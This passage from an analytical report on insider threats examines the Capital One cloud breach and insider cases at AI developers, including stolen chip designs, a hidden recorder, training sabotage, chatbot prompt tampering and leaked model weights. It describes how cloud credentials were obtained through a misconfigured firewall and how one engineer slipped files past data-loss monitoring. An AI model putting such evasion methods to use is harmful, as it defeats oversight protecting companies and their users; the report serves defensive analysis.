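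She then needed credentials. A program running on an AWS virtual machine often has to use other services, such as storage. To save engineers from writing a permanent access key into the program, AWS provides a local service that gives the machine temporary credentials, with the permissions of a "role" the customer has assigned to it. Only software on the machine can reach this service, which normally keeps outsiders from getting the credentials. But if a faulty firewall relays an outsider's request, it reaches the service from inside the machine and looks legitimate. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF), because the attacker gets a server to make the request for them.

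S3 stores files in named containers called buckets. In the last step, Thompson used the firewall's role to list more than 700 of Capital One's folders or buckets and copy files from those the role had permission to read. AWS carried out the commands because the credentials were valid. However, a firewall has no obvious need to read credit card applications, and Capital One told the FBI that this role did not normally list buckets at all. If the bank had given the role narrower permissions, the stolen credentials would have been much less useful.

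Capital One had protected some details, such as many Social Security numbers, by encrypting them or replacing them with substitute values, but it had left applicants' names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories readable.

The Ninth Circuit states that Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 entities and stole data from at least 30, including Capital One, a state agency, a public university and a foreign telecommunications group. She also created virtual machines in some customers' accounts and used them to mine cryptocurrency, and the customers were billed for it.

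Capital One counted 100 million people affected in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*. The data included about 144,700 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance numbers. Thompson did not sell or distribute the data, although she researched ways to profit from it. The appeals court put the damage at no less than $40 million, while the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency* puts it at more than $250 million without explaining the figure.

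### Did she need to have worked at Amazon?

There is a reasonable case that Thompson's old job gave her the knowledge she needed for the breach. She had worked on the service from which she took the data. She understood how AWS's roles, credentials and buckets fit together, and she wrote a script that found and exploited the same fault at many companies, which a beginner could hardly have done. Her past employment might be enough to make her an insider under CISA's broad definition.

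Some news coverage made the link to Amazon look closer than it was. Burnson (2022), in *Ex-Amazon cloud worker convicted of massive Capital One hack*, wrote that the former Amazon worker had hacked "into the company's cloud servers", which makes it sound as if she had returned to systems she once ran. Amazon owned the hardware, but customers rented the servers and had set up the faulty firewalls.

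The other view is that any skilled outsider could have done the same, and the history of the weakness supports it. A security researcher gave a prominent public demonstration of SSRF attacks on AWS in 2014, the year before Thompson started working there, and specialists kept discussing the problem at major conferences. Google had built in protection against such attacks in 2013, and Microsoft did so in 2017, according to a letter from two US senators quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services*. In August 2018, about seven months before Thompson's first known intrusion, an outside researcher urged AWS to do the same, CIO Dive reported. Amazon promised to look into it, according to American Banker.

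The senators and Amazon disagreed about who was at fault, but both described an attack that an outsider could carry out. The senators wanted to show that Amazon was to blame, so they had a reason to stress how well known the weakness was. Amazon's account, which was meant to put the blame on its customer, didn't depend on any company secret either. Its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, argued that someone who had got through the firewall could have reached the data in several ways.

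Amazon's response also suggests that the faults were visible from outside. According to Banking Dive, Schmidt said the steps AWS was taking to help customers included scanning public internet addresses, though the article apparently misread "IP" as "intellectual property". Thompson had also found her victims by scanning public addresses.

Thompson's job at AWS is further evidence against the insider theory. She had worked on S3, the storage service, but the weakness was in how virtual machines obtained their credentials. Her S3 experience would have helped her most with listing and copying files, which engineers at AWS's customers do every day with the same commands.

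Thompson's years at Amazon may still have made her quicker, or taught her how often customers misconfigure their systems. The court documents do not cover this. But that would be general skill rather than inside knowledge, and many people who have never worked for AWS know its products well. Inside knowledge would be something like a flaw that Amazon had kept confidential, or a memory of which customers had left their systems open. Thompson apparently had neither, since she needed to search millions of addresses.

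Prosecutors described Thompson's crimes as "grounded in spite, revenge, and willful disregard for the law", which could suggest a grudge against her former employer, AWS. They did not name the target of the revenge in their press release, and Thompson blamed the customers for protecting their data badly. A grudge would help explain why she chose AWS's customers, but it would not have given her access.

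### Who was responsible for the weakness?

Capital One acknowledged a configuration fault in its firewall, and its chief executive, Richard Fairbank, apologised to those affected. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden on 13 August 2019, Schmidt also blamed the firewall, which Capital One had installed, and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". He wrote that SSRF "was not the primary factor".

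Wyden had already questioned this division of blame, arguing that if several organisations make similar mistakes, "it is time to ask whether the underlying technology needs to be made safer" (Finextra's *US lawmakers intensify questioning over Capital One data breach* (2019)). Later that year he and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, which they said "shares some responsibility" for the theft. An AWS spokesperson called their letter "baseless and a publicity attempt from opportunistic politicians".

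The court record later strengthened Wyden's argument. Thompson got credentials from at least 200 entities, too many to blame on one bank's carelessness. But 200 is a small number beside the millions of addresses she scanned, so most customers had probably avoided the mistake. Capital One could have prevented the theft of its data by correcting its firewall or the role's permissions, and Amazon could have prevented it by making its credential service harder to reach through a faulty firewall.

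Regulators penalised only the bank. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before it began moving its systems to the cloud in about 2015. The OCC also criticised the bank's network security and handling of alerts. It found that internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses, and that the board had not held managers to account for some of the weaknesses the auditors did report. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

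The Federal Reserve issued a separate order requiring Capital One's board to submit a plan for better risk management, CIO Dive reported. The OCC imposed a programme of improvements, which it ended in August 2022. The OCC was judging how Capital One managed its own risks and did not assess the design of AWS's products, so these decisions do not clear Amazon.

Customers sued Capital One and Amazon, and in September 2020 a federal judge in Virginia allowed claims including negligence to proceed, at least in part, against both companies, according to Mealey's (2020). Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) overstated the ruling by saying that Amazon "can't avoid liability", since the judge had decided only that the claims could continue. Capital One later paid $190 million to settle customers' lawsuits, more than twice the OCC's fine.

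Amazon changed its credential service in November 2019. In the new version, software must first request a secret token, using a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on, and then present the token each time it asks for credentials. By default, the reply containing the token cannot travel beyond the virtual machine. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* claims that these measures would stop the vast majority of attacks through faulty firewalls and server-side request forgery (SSRF).

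Amazon also said in the announcement that the old version was "fully secure". That is true only if customers configure everything else correctly, and Amazon had just added a defence against the kind of mistake that exposed Capital One. It also left the old version switched on by default, so customers had to turn it off to get the full benefit. In 2023 Amazon announced that new types of virtual machine would support only the new version unless customers enabled the old one, InfoQ (2023) reported. The delay left the safer setting optional for about four years, though Amazon had a practical reason to wait, because customers' existing programs relied on the old service and could have stopped working.

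### What offboarding could not have prevented

It is more accurate to call Thompson an outside hacker who had once worked for the provider than an insider. Of the four kinds of insider case, the breach is closest to the fourth, in which a former worker has only knowledge left. It fits poorly even there, because Thompson had not left recently and the knowledge she is known to have used was available outside Amazon.

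Classifying the Capital One breach as insider abuse would add 98 million people to any count of victims, more than a thousand times the 69,461 exposed by the bribery scheme at Coinbase. Readers might then conclude, without support from Thompson's case, that former staff with leftover access are the main threat to people's data.

Perfect offboarding in 2016 would not have prevented the breach. Even if Amazon had closed all of Paige Thompson's accounts, cancelled every key she had seen and collected her laptop, she could still have obtained credentials through the faulty firewall in 2019. A confidentiality agreement would not have helped either, because she did not need to reveal or use a secret. Nor would better checks on departing staff at Capital One, because she had never worked there.

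A former engineer who remembered an unpublished flaw would be a better example of someone with inside knowledge but no access. Offboarding could not remove that knowledge, but fixing the flaw would make it useless. A company could ask departing engineers which weaknesses they know about and fix the serious ones first. Asking Thompson about this weakness in 2016 would have told Amazon little, because a researcher had already publicly demonstrated it in 2014.

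## What have insiders done at AI developers?

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, committed the best-documented insider theft at an AI developer. He copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The evidence in the other cases is weaker. Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room. China's ByteDance accuses a former intern of sabotaging its model training, and xAI has said that someone changed its chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Meta and Mistral lost control of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, after giving copies to outsiders.

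### Google's chip and supercomputer designs

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware, software and models. In a superseding indictment of February 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice sorted the trade secrets he took into seven categories. Three concern the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs. They cover the chip's instructions and components, the machines built around it, and the software that distributes work among thousands of chips. Two categories cover the equivalent machines and software for graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys from another company. The last two cover a network card that moves data quickly between servers.

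These documents were valuable because a company that can buy AI chips may still struggle to make them work as a single machine. A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so thousands of chips have to divide the work and constantly exchange results. None of the seven categories consists of model weights, so a reader of the files would learn more about how to build a computer for training a model like Google's Gemini but would not obtain the model itself.

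When prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, they said he had stolen more than 500 files, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They later raised the number to more than 1,000. The Wire China, which covered the trial, gives a total of more than 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors said 2,425 contained trade secrets. Prosecutors therefore did not present about five-sixths of the pages as trade secrets, though much of that material was confidential.

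Ding copied documents for almost a year, from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Google had software that watched for confidential documents leaving its network, but the software relied partly on identifiers such as a document's author or the folder it came from. Ding pasted text and screenshots from the original files into the notes application on his work laptop, which removed those identifiers, and uploaded the notes to a personal account. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, explained this to the jury. Witnesses also said the data the team had to deal with included about six million uploads and downloads a day from company devices.

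That volume only partly excuses Google, because it had a record of the whole year of uploads, which its investigators found when they finally searched Ding's history. He had sent nearly 600 documents to a personal account in the first three months, and a check on how much each employee was uploading to such accounts might have detected this without identifying any of the documents. However, he had kept extensive notes on his laptop since his first day at Google, so the note-taking alone would not have seemed strange to anyone who knew him.

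Google's controls on location failed too. According to the indictment, the company compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in, and automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China. In early December 2023, while Ding was in China, an intern in California scanned Ding's badge on three days at his request. Ding still uploaded files from Google's network, and The Wire China reports that Google did not flag the mismatch between the locations of his badge and his laptop. The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office. If that is right, the badge records were already unreliable, and an analyst who saw a mismatch might have dismissed it as a favour between colleagues.

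Google did catch one upload, of 66 files that Ding sent to a second personal account on about 2 December. Some contained information about employees, so the security team suspected he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video on 8 December, when it was 1 a.m. in China, and noticed that the room was very dark. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his own work and had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything confidential, and Fuller closed the case.

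Fuller had asked Ding to certify that he was being honest, although Google could have checked this against its logs. More than 1,000 confidential files were still in the first account. Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement. Google discovered the earlier uploads at the end of the month, when an outsider told it that Ding had presented his own company in Beijing.

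Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour of the tip but did not lock his laptop until the next morning. In between, he went to the office on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of the exported files from the laptop. Deleting them did him little good, because copies remained in his personal account and the laptop's activity logs recorded the deletions. Opexus made a similar mistake in 2025 when it left Muneeb Akhter with his work laptop after dismissing him.

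### The work for Chinese companies

Ding had been looking for a job in China since 2020, through a recruiter who introduced him to six companies without success. In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, he spoke to Yuan Ye, chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that worked on training AI with data held in different places. Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf while still a Google employee, and he never told Google about his work for Rongshu.

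In August 2022, Yuan asked whether Ding could tell Rongshu's software group about Google's internal document library. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. That distinction also matters in Paige Thompson's case, but Ding still worked at Google and had already put hundreds of the documents in his own account.

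He left Rongshu in April 2023 and started a company called Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for running AI supercomputers. To get it into MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups, he allegedly set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president and used it to give himself a reference. He also sent MiraclePlus a demonstration video of technology that prosecutors argued was Google's. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 refers to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

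Prosecutors told the jury that the stolen files would have let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. His lawyers said he had kept notes for his own career. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," one said in closing, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the charged documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them. An expert for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. The recruiter's messages lend this some support, since one company had worried that Google's engineers might adapt badly elsewhere because Google builds so much of its own infrastructure. But design documents can save a competitor from expensive mistakes even if they aren't enough to copy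 the whole system.

The two sides also disagreed about how closely Google guarded the files. According to the indictment, only employees whose duties related to the subject could open them. The defence said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents at issue. It also argued that some had no confidentiality notice and that some of the information had already appeared in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The defence may well have been right about some of the documents, but the jury found Ding guilty on all seven counts of trade secret theft, which required it to find that Google had taken reasonable steps to protect the information.

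It is less clear whom Ding meant to benefit. He had applied for a Chinese government talent programme and listed state-owned companies among his prospective customers, and the jury convicted him of both economic espionage and theft. In August 2026 the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft convictions, which he is appealing. The judge wrote that there was "no indication at trial" that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft is more troubling for Google because a disorganised thief got past its monitoring for a year. The US government still treats Ding's business contacts as a threat, and in October 2026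 it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

### A recorder in an OpenAI meeting room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper, apparently about two days earlier. Federal authorities arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has tested the account that follows.

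According to prosecutors, security cameras showed Alfozan near the room, which he had no authority to enter, on several dates. On 5 October he allegedly went in and seemed to look behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that he left a bag in another room the same day, and that OpenAI's security staff found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder in it. Prosecutors say that a search of his home turned up similar electronic components, and that he used his wife's ChatGPT account to research how to build such a recorder. If these details are accurate, the evidence tying him to the device is strong.

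Prosecutors say he chose the room with help from an internal AI assistant, asking it which meeting rooms OpenAI's leaders used and where they met outside partners. Anyone arranging a meeting might ask the same questions, so there was little reason for the assistant to refuse. A recorder also bypasses the controls on computer files. Nobody has to open a document, so the loss doesn't appear in any access log. This recorder was allegedly also modified so that no data could pass between it and the television.

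The evidence of a link to Saudi Arabia is more open to interpretation. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI initiative there. In May 2026 this person wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100", meaning he agreed, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026). Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he said he was waiting for his shares to vest. These messages show someone trying to recruit him for a job but, as described, do not show anyone asking him for recordings.

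Alfozan had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby son for 12 October. After his arrest, his wife and son left without him. Prosecutors say the Saudi government had paid for their original tickets and a Saudi military official bought the replacements. The defence says this official is the wife's brother-in-law and she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage. Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and his ticket "prepaid" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

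Prosecutors used the flights and the Saudi contacts to argue that he might flee, and on 19 October a judge ordered him held. They have charged him only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, a charge the two Twitter employees faced. He entered his plea on 6 November, and the court set the next hearing for 17 November.

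TechSpot reported in October 2026 that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. This is the company's own assessment, and it concerns a different kind of access from the one in the charge, which involves a microphone. Executives' conversations could still be very valuable. Prosecutors say that senior staff, business partners and government officials met in the rooms the defendant targeted.

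### ByteDance's training runs

Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models. Posts about the incident had already spread widely on Chinese social media. ByteDance says that the intern, a doctoral student named Tian Keyu, wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to disrupt a research team's training runs. It dismissed him in August.

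Tian's alleged motive was dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources, according to an internal notice to staff described by MARKETING-INTERACTIVE. Training a large model ties up many expensive chips for days or weeks, and researchers in one group often compete for them. A researcher who sabotaged a rival's training run could waste the rival's time as well as the company's money. Training runs also fail because of ordinary faults, so colleagues may spend weeks looking for a bug before they suspect sabotage.

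ByteDance sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. The company says he disrupted a research project in its commercial technology team but did not affect official projects or other business, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). It has rejected rumours that the damage ran to many millions of dollars and involved thousands of chips, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. ByteDance has a reason to give a low figure for the harm, which would reassure customers and investors, and a reason to give a high one, which would support its claim for damages. The sum it is asking for is probably roughly the most it thought it could prove.

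The reports include little of Tian's side. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that he did not immediately respond to emails about the lawsuit. According to MARKETING-INTERACTIVE, the company sued partly because he seemed unaware that he had done anything wrong. That might mean that he denied the sabotage, or that he admitted changing the code but saw nothing improper in it. These reports date from late 2024, before the court had heard the case, and the accusation remains an allegation.

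### Grok's instructions

A chatbot's developer can change its behaviour without retraining it. Before each conversation, the program gives the model a "system prompt", standing instructions that users normally do not see. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change the chatbot's answers to every user at once.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company reversed the change. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints xAI's statement.

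xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but it said that the process "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI promised further checks so that employees could not change the prompt without a review, which implies that an employee had done so. It didn't say what had happened to those involved, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

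In February 2025 xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for politically biased answers from Grok, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If both explanations are true, three months later the company still could not stop one person from rewriting Grok's instructions. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not said whether the May change was responsible.

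Nobody outside xAI can easily check that the changes were unauthorised. If a manager ordered them, they were not an abuse of privileged access, and a company embarrassed by its product has an obvious reason to call them unauthorised. xAI's account may be true, but without a named employee, a disciplinary record or a court case, little supports it except the company's own statements.

xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change. This gives outsiders a chance to notice a strange instruction, provided that the published text matches the one in use. They could not notice a change made somewhere else, such as in the training data. The May change was also unusually easy to spot, because Grok brought up South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. An instruction that slanted only the answers to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

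### Leaked weights: LLaMA and Mistral

Ding, Alfozan and Tian are not accused of taking model weights. The two leaks of weights, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, differed from their cases because each developer had already given copies to people outside the company.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a large language model, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that allowed only research. About a week later, the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*. Developers anywhere could then run the model without Meta's approval. The leaker might have been a recipient or someone with whom a recipient had shared the files, and did not necessarily work for Meta.

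That June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complaining that Meta's vetting and safeguards seemed to have been minimal and that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but every approved researcher received a complete working copy, so Meta was relying on the discretion of all of them and the security of their computers. Meta also had no way to take the copies back. An employer can cancel an access key, but anyone who has the weights can keep running the model without the developer's help.

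A model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan in early 2024. Users guessed from its performance that it came from Mistral, a French AI company, and some suspected Mistral of leaking it deliberately. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the model was the company's and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. This account comes only from Mistral, but it is plausible because Mensch was admitting that the company had let a customer hold the weights and that the arrangement had failed.

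The employee was an insider at Mistral's customer, which was a custodian of the weights, meaning an organisation that stores or runs them. Mistral could control its own staff's access, but it depended on the customer to control this employee's. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a company recognise its own file. Mistral may have used the watermark to trace the leak, if it gave each customer a different one. A watermark can help identify a leaker and may deter some people, but it doesn't stop a copy from working.

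Mensch played down the loss by calling Miqu an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Mistral had built it on Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked version was also quantised, meaning that its numbers had been rounded to make the file smaller, which usually lowers quality somewhat. Yet it equalled or beat Mixtral, then the strongest model Mistral had released openly, in most early tests by users, and only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better on one benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. A developer may guard an older model less carefully once it has a newer one, but the old weights may still be worth taking for someone who could not otherwise get either.

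## How were the abuses discovered, and how long did they go unnoticed?

Companies mostly discovered snooping and copying months later, usually because someone told them. They discovered large deletions almost immediately because a service stopped working. Time to discovery here means the time from the first known misuse to when the victim company learned of it.

According to Wu, Ali Alzabarah's alleged access to Twitter users' data lasted 181 days, from 21 May to 18 November 2015. Twitter confronted him on 2 December, so it discovered the access no more than 195 days after the first lookup. It may have found out sooner, because managers must have known something before they called him in.

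| Case | First known misuse | Discovery | Time to discovery | Who noticed | Did existing records show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Barksdale (press accounts) | Spring 2010 | By July 2010 | Up to about 4 months, perhaps longer | Teenagers and parents | Yes |
| Yahoo, Ruiz (convicted) | 2012 | 21 June 2018 | 5½ to 6½ years | Other engineers | Unclear |
| Twitter, Alzabarah (charged) | 21 May 2015 | By 2 December 2015 | Up to 195 days | An outside source, by a press account | Yes |
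| Ring, viewing of at least 81 women (alleged) | June 2017 | By August 2017 | Up to 3 months | A co-worker | In part |
| Ring, cameras given as gifts (alleged) | March 2018 | August 2020 | About 29 months | A whistleblower | Unclear |
| Cisco, Ramesh (convicted) | 24 September 2018 | Probably the same day | Probably hours | Users lost service | Probably |
| Capital One, Thompson (convicted; an outsider) | 12 March 2019 | By late July 2019 | About 4 months | A stranger | Yes |
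| Ubiquiti, Sharp (convicted) | December 2020 | By 11 January 2021 | Up to 6 weeks | The company | In part; he had altered them |
| Google, Ding (convicted of theft; appealing) | 21 May 2022 | 29 December 2023 | 587 days | An outsider | Yes |
| Coinbase, support agents (alleged) | September to December 2024 | 11 May 2025, for the whole campaign | 4 to 8 months | Coinbase caught some agents; an extortionist revealed the rest | Yes |
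| Opexus, deletions (both brothers convicted) | 18 February 2025 | Probably the same day, within a week at most | Hours to a week | Products went offline | Yes |
| OpenAI, Alfozan (charged; pleaded not guilty) | About 28 September 2026 | About 30 September 2026 | About 2 days | OpenAI staff | Yes, on camera |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The start of the Google case in 2010 depends on Gawker's sources, and the two dates for Coinbase come from opposing sides in a dispute. The discovery times for Cisco and Opexus are inferred from the outages. In any of the cases that went unnoticed at first, there may have been misuse before the earliest known instance.

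Ahmad Abouammo is not in the table because Wu does not say when Twitter learned of his lookups. He first looked up @mujtahidd's account on 12 December 2014 and resigned 161 days later, apparently before anyone at the company had noticed the lookups.

Nine of the cases involved reading or copying stored data. Their median time to discovery was between four and eight months. The shortest took at most six weeks and the longest about six years.

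### Who noticed

At Google in 2010, the victims noticed the abuse because the engineer, David Barksdale, reportedly taunted one teenager and unblocked himself after another had blocked him. Route Fifty's *Google fires engineer for stalking* suggests that the unblocking got him caught. Users can't see when an employee only reads their messages.

Twitter probably learned about Alzabarah from someone outside the company. The Ninth Circuit cites an October 2018 New York Times article reporting that someone warned Twitter in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed him. The court only repeated the newspaper's account, and Wu's affidavit does not address this. If the article is right, someone outside Twitter knew about the spying before the company did, even though Twitter's own systems had recorded the lookups. Facebook similarly learned from a stranger's tweet in 2018 that one of its security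 engineers was allegedly stalking women.

Google caught one of Linwei Ding's uploads in early December 2023, about 560 days after his copying began, but closed the case. He was later exposed because he had publicized his own company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had presented it at an investor conference in Beijing that November. He told the audience that he could replicate Google's supercomputing platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*.

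Google heard about the talk on 29 December, three days after Ding resigned. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reports that officials then reviewed surveillance footage, which exposed the false badge scans, and searched his network history, which revealed the uploads. In the 27 days between the two steps, Ding had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

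Colleagues uncovered the abuse at Yahoo and the worst of the alleged abuse at Ring. They see how a person behaves as well as what the computer records, which may be why the woman at Ring recognized a problem that her supervisor at first took for normal work. But colleagues do not always detect abuse, and they can take years to do so. Reyes Daniel Ruiz worked among engineers for about six years after his first known break-ins before any of them noticed something suspicious.

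There are few clear examples of a company's own monitoring catching abuse by staff. In the two closest cases, Coinbase caught some of its support agents and Google caught Ding's December upload, but each company missed the rest of the abuse until an outsider revealed it.

Two other companies discovered the abuses themselves, but monitoring software may have had little to do with it. Ubiquiti found out about the theft of its files within six weeks, though it is unclear whether a system raised an alarm or an engineer happened to look. OpenAI staff found the recorder itself.

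### Why deletion shows and copying does not

Reading a record doesn't change it, so the user notices nothing and the service keeps running. The provider's software treats the request as successful because the reader had permission. Deleting a database, by contrast, breaks every program that depends on it, and customers complain.

Opexus had two kinds of abuse within three weeks. One was a set of deletions that took its products offline. The other was Sohaib Akhter's password lookup on 1 February 2025, which the company apparently did not notice before it dismissed him.

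Much older cases show the same pattern. The *Insider Threat Study* by the U.S. Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 acts of sabotage that insiders committed in US infrastructure sectors between 1996 and 2002. Organisations detected most of the attacks only after a system behaved oddly or became unavailable.

It is also easier to notice damage than to find out who caused it. In one of the study's examples, a new administrator saw someone probing the network and tightened its security, but investigators did not identify the intruder, a former consultant, until several weeks later. Ubiquiti knew about the theft of its data before it knew that the thief was on the team investigating it.

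Sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault can take longer to recognise. The alleged disruption of ByteDance's training runs could have gone undiscovered for anywhere from a few weeks to three months.

Hidden abuse often comes to light when the person uses the data in a way others can see. Barksdale taunted a boy, the Coinbase extortionists demanded money, and Ding made a sales pitch. Outsiders have much less to notice when someone reads the data and tells no one. *An Ugly Truth* reports that most of the Facebook staff who looked up women did no more than look, so Facebook must have found at least some of them without such clues. The book's figures don't show how.

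### Logs and reviews

In five of the cases in the table (two at Google and one each at Twitter, Capital One and Coinbase), the company already had records of the misuse when someone outside its workforce prompted it to look. Such records shorten the time to discovery only if someone reviews them and checks whether there was a reason for each access.

If a reviewer had questioned Alzabarah the day after his alleged mass lookups of 14 June 2015, Twitter could have discovered his activity around 170 days sooner. Even that would have been too late for the four people whose details Bader Binasaker had saved in a note on 6 June.

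The records mainly helped the FBI, which could match Alzabarah's lookups to his phone calls with Binasaker, since nobody at Twitter seems to have acted on them in time. Such evidence is valuable in court but does little to protect a dissident whose phone number the Saudi government already has.

Unread logs can still help a company respond once it has a reason to look. After the parents complained, Google could easily see from its log files what Barksdale had been doing, according to Route Fifty. But the company must still have the logs by then. Ding finished the main copying on 2 May 2023, almost eight months before Google discovered it. If Google had erased its network records after six months, they would have contained no trace of that copying. Nickolas Sharp changed how long Ubiquiti kept its logs, presumably because he understood this.

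Reviewers can find abuse hard to spot because it can look like ordinary work, as it did at Ring. In cases collected by Carnegie Mellon University (2006), the typical insider fraudster used their own username and ordinary commands, from the workplace and during working hours. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) similarly says that misuse in general is hard to detect as it happens because the employer granted the access for legitimate duties.

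Verizon also reports that a simple review of the activity of departing staff with sensitive access has caught numerous breaches in its dataset. Such a review on the day Ding resigned would have found the uploads three days sooner, but he had already downloaded the files by then. A review at departure is therefore better at limiting later harm than at preventing the theft.

### From discovery to charges

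The date of the charges does not reliably show when a company discovered the abuse. Twitter confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, but the FBI's complaint against him and Abouammo is dated 5 November 2019, almost four years later. Google discovered Ding's uploads at the end of December 2023, the FBI searched his home in January, and prosecutors charged him in March. In the OpenAI case, the arrest came about nine days after the recorder was discovered.

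Outside events can also affect when investigators act. FBI agents interviewed Abouammo on 20 October 2018, the day the New York Times published its article about Saudi Arabia and Twitter. According to the Ninth Circuit, the agents had flown to Seattle the night before because they knew the article would reveal their investigation. Measuring time to discovery by the date of charges would therefore add several years in which Twitter already knew about Alzabarah and had cut off his access.

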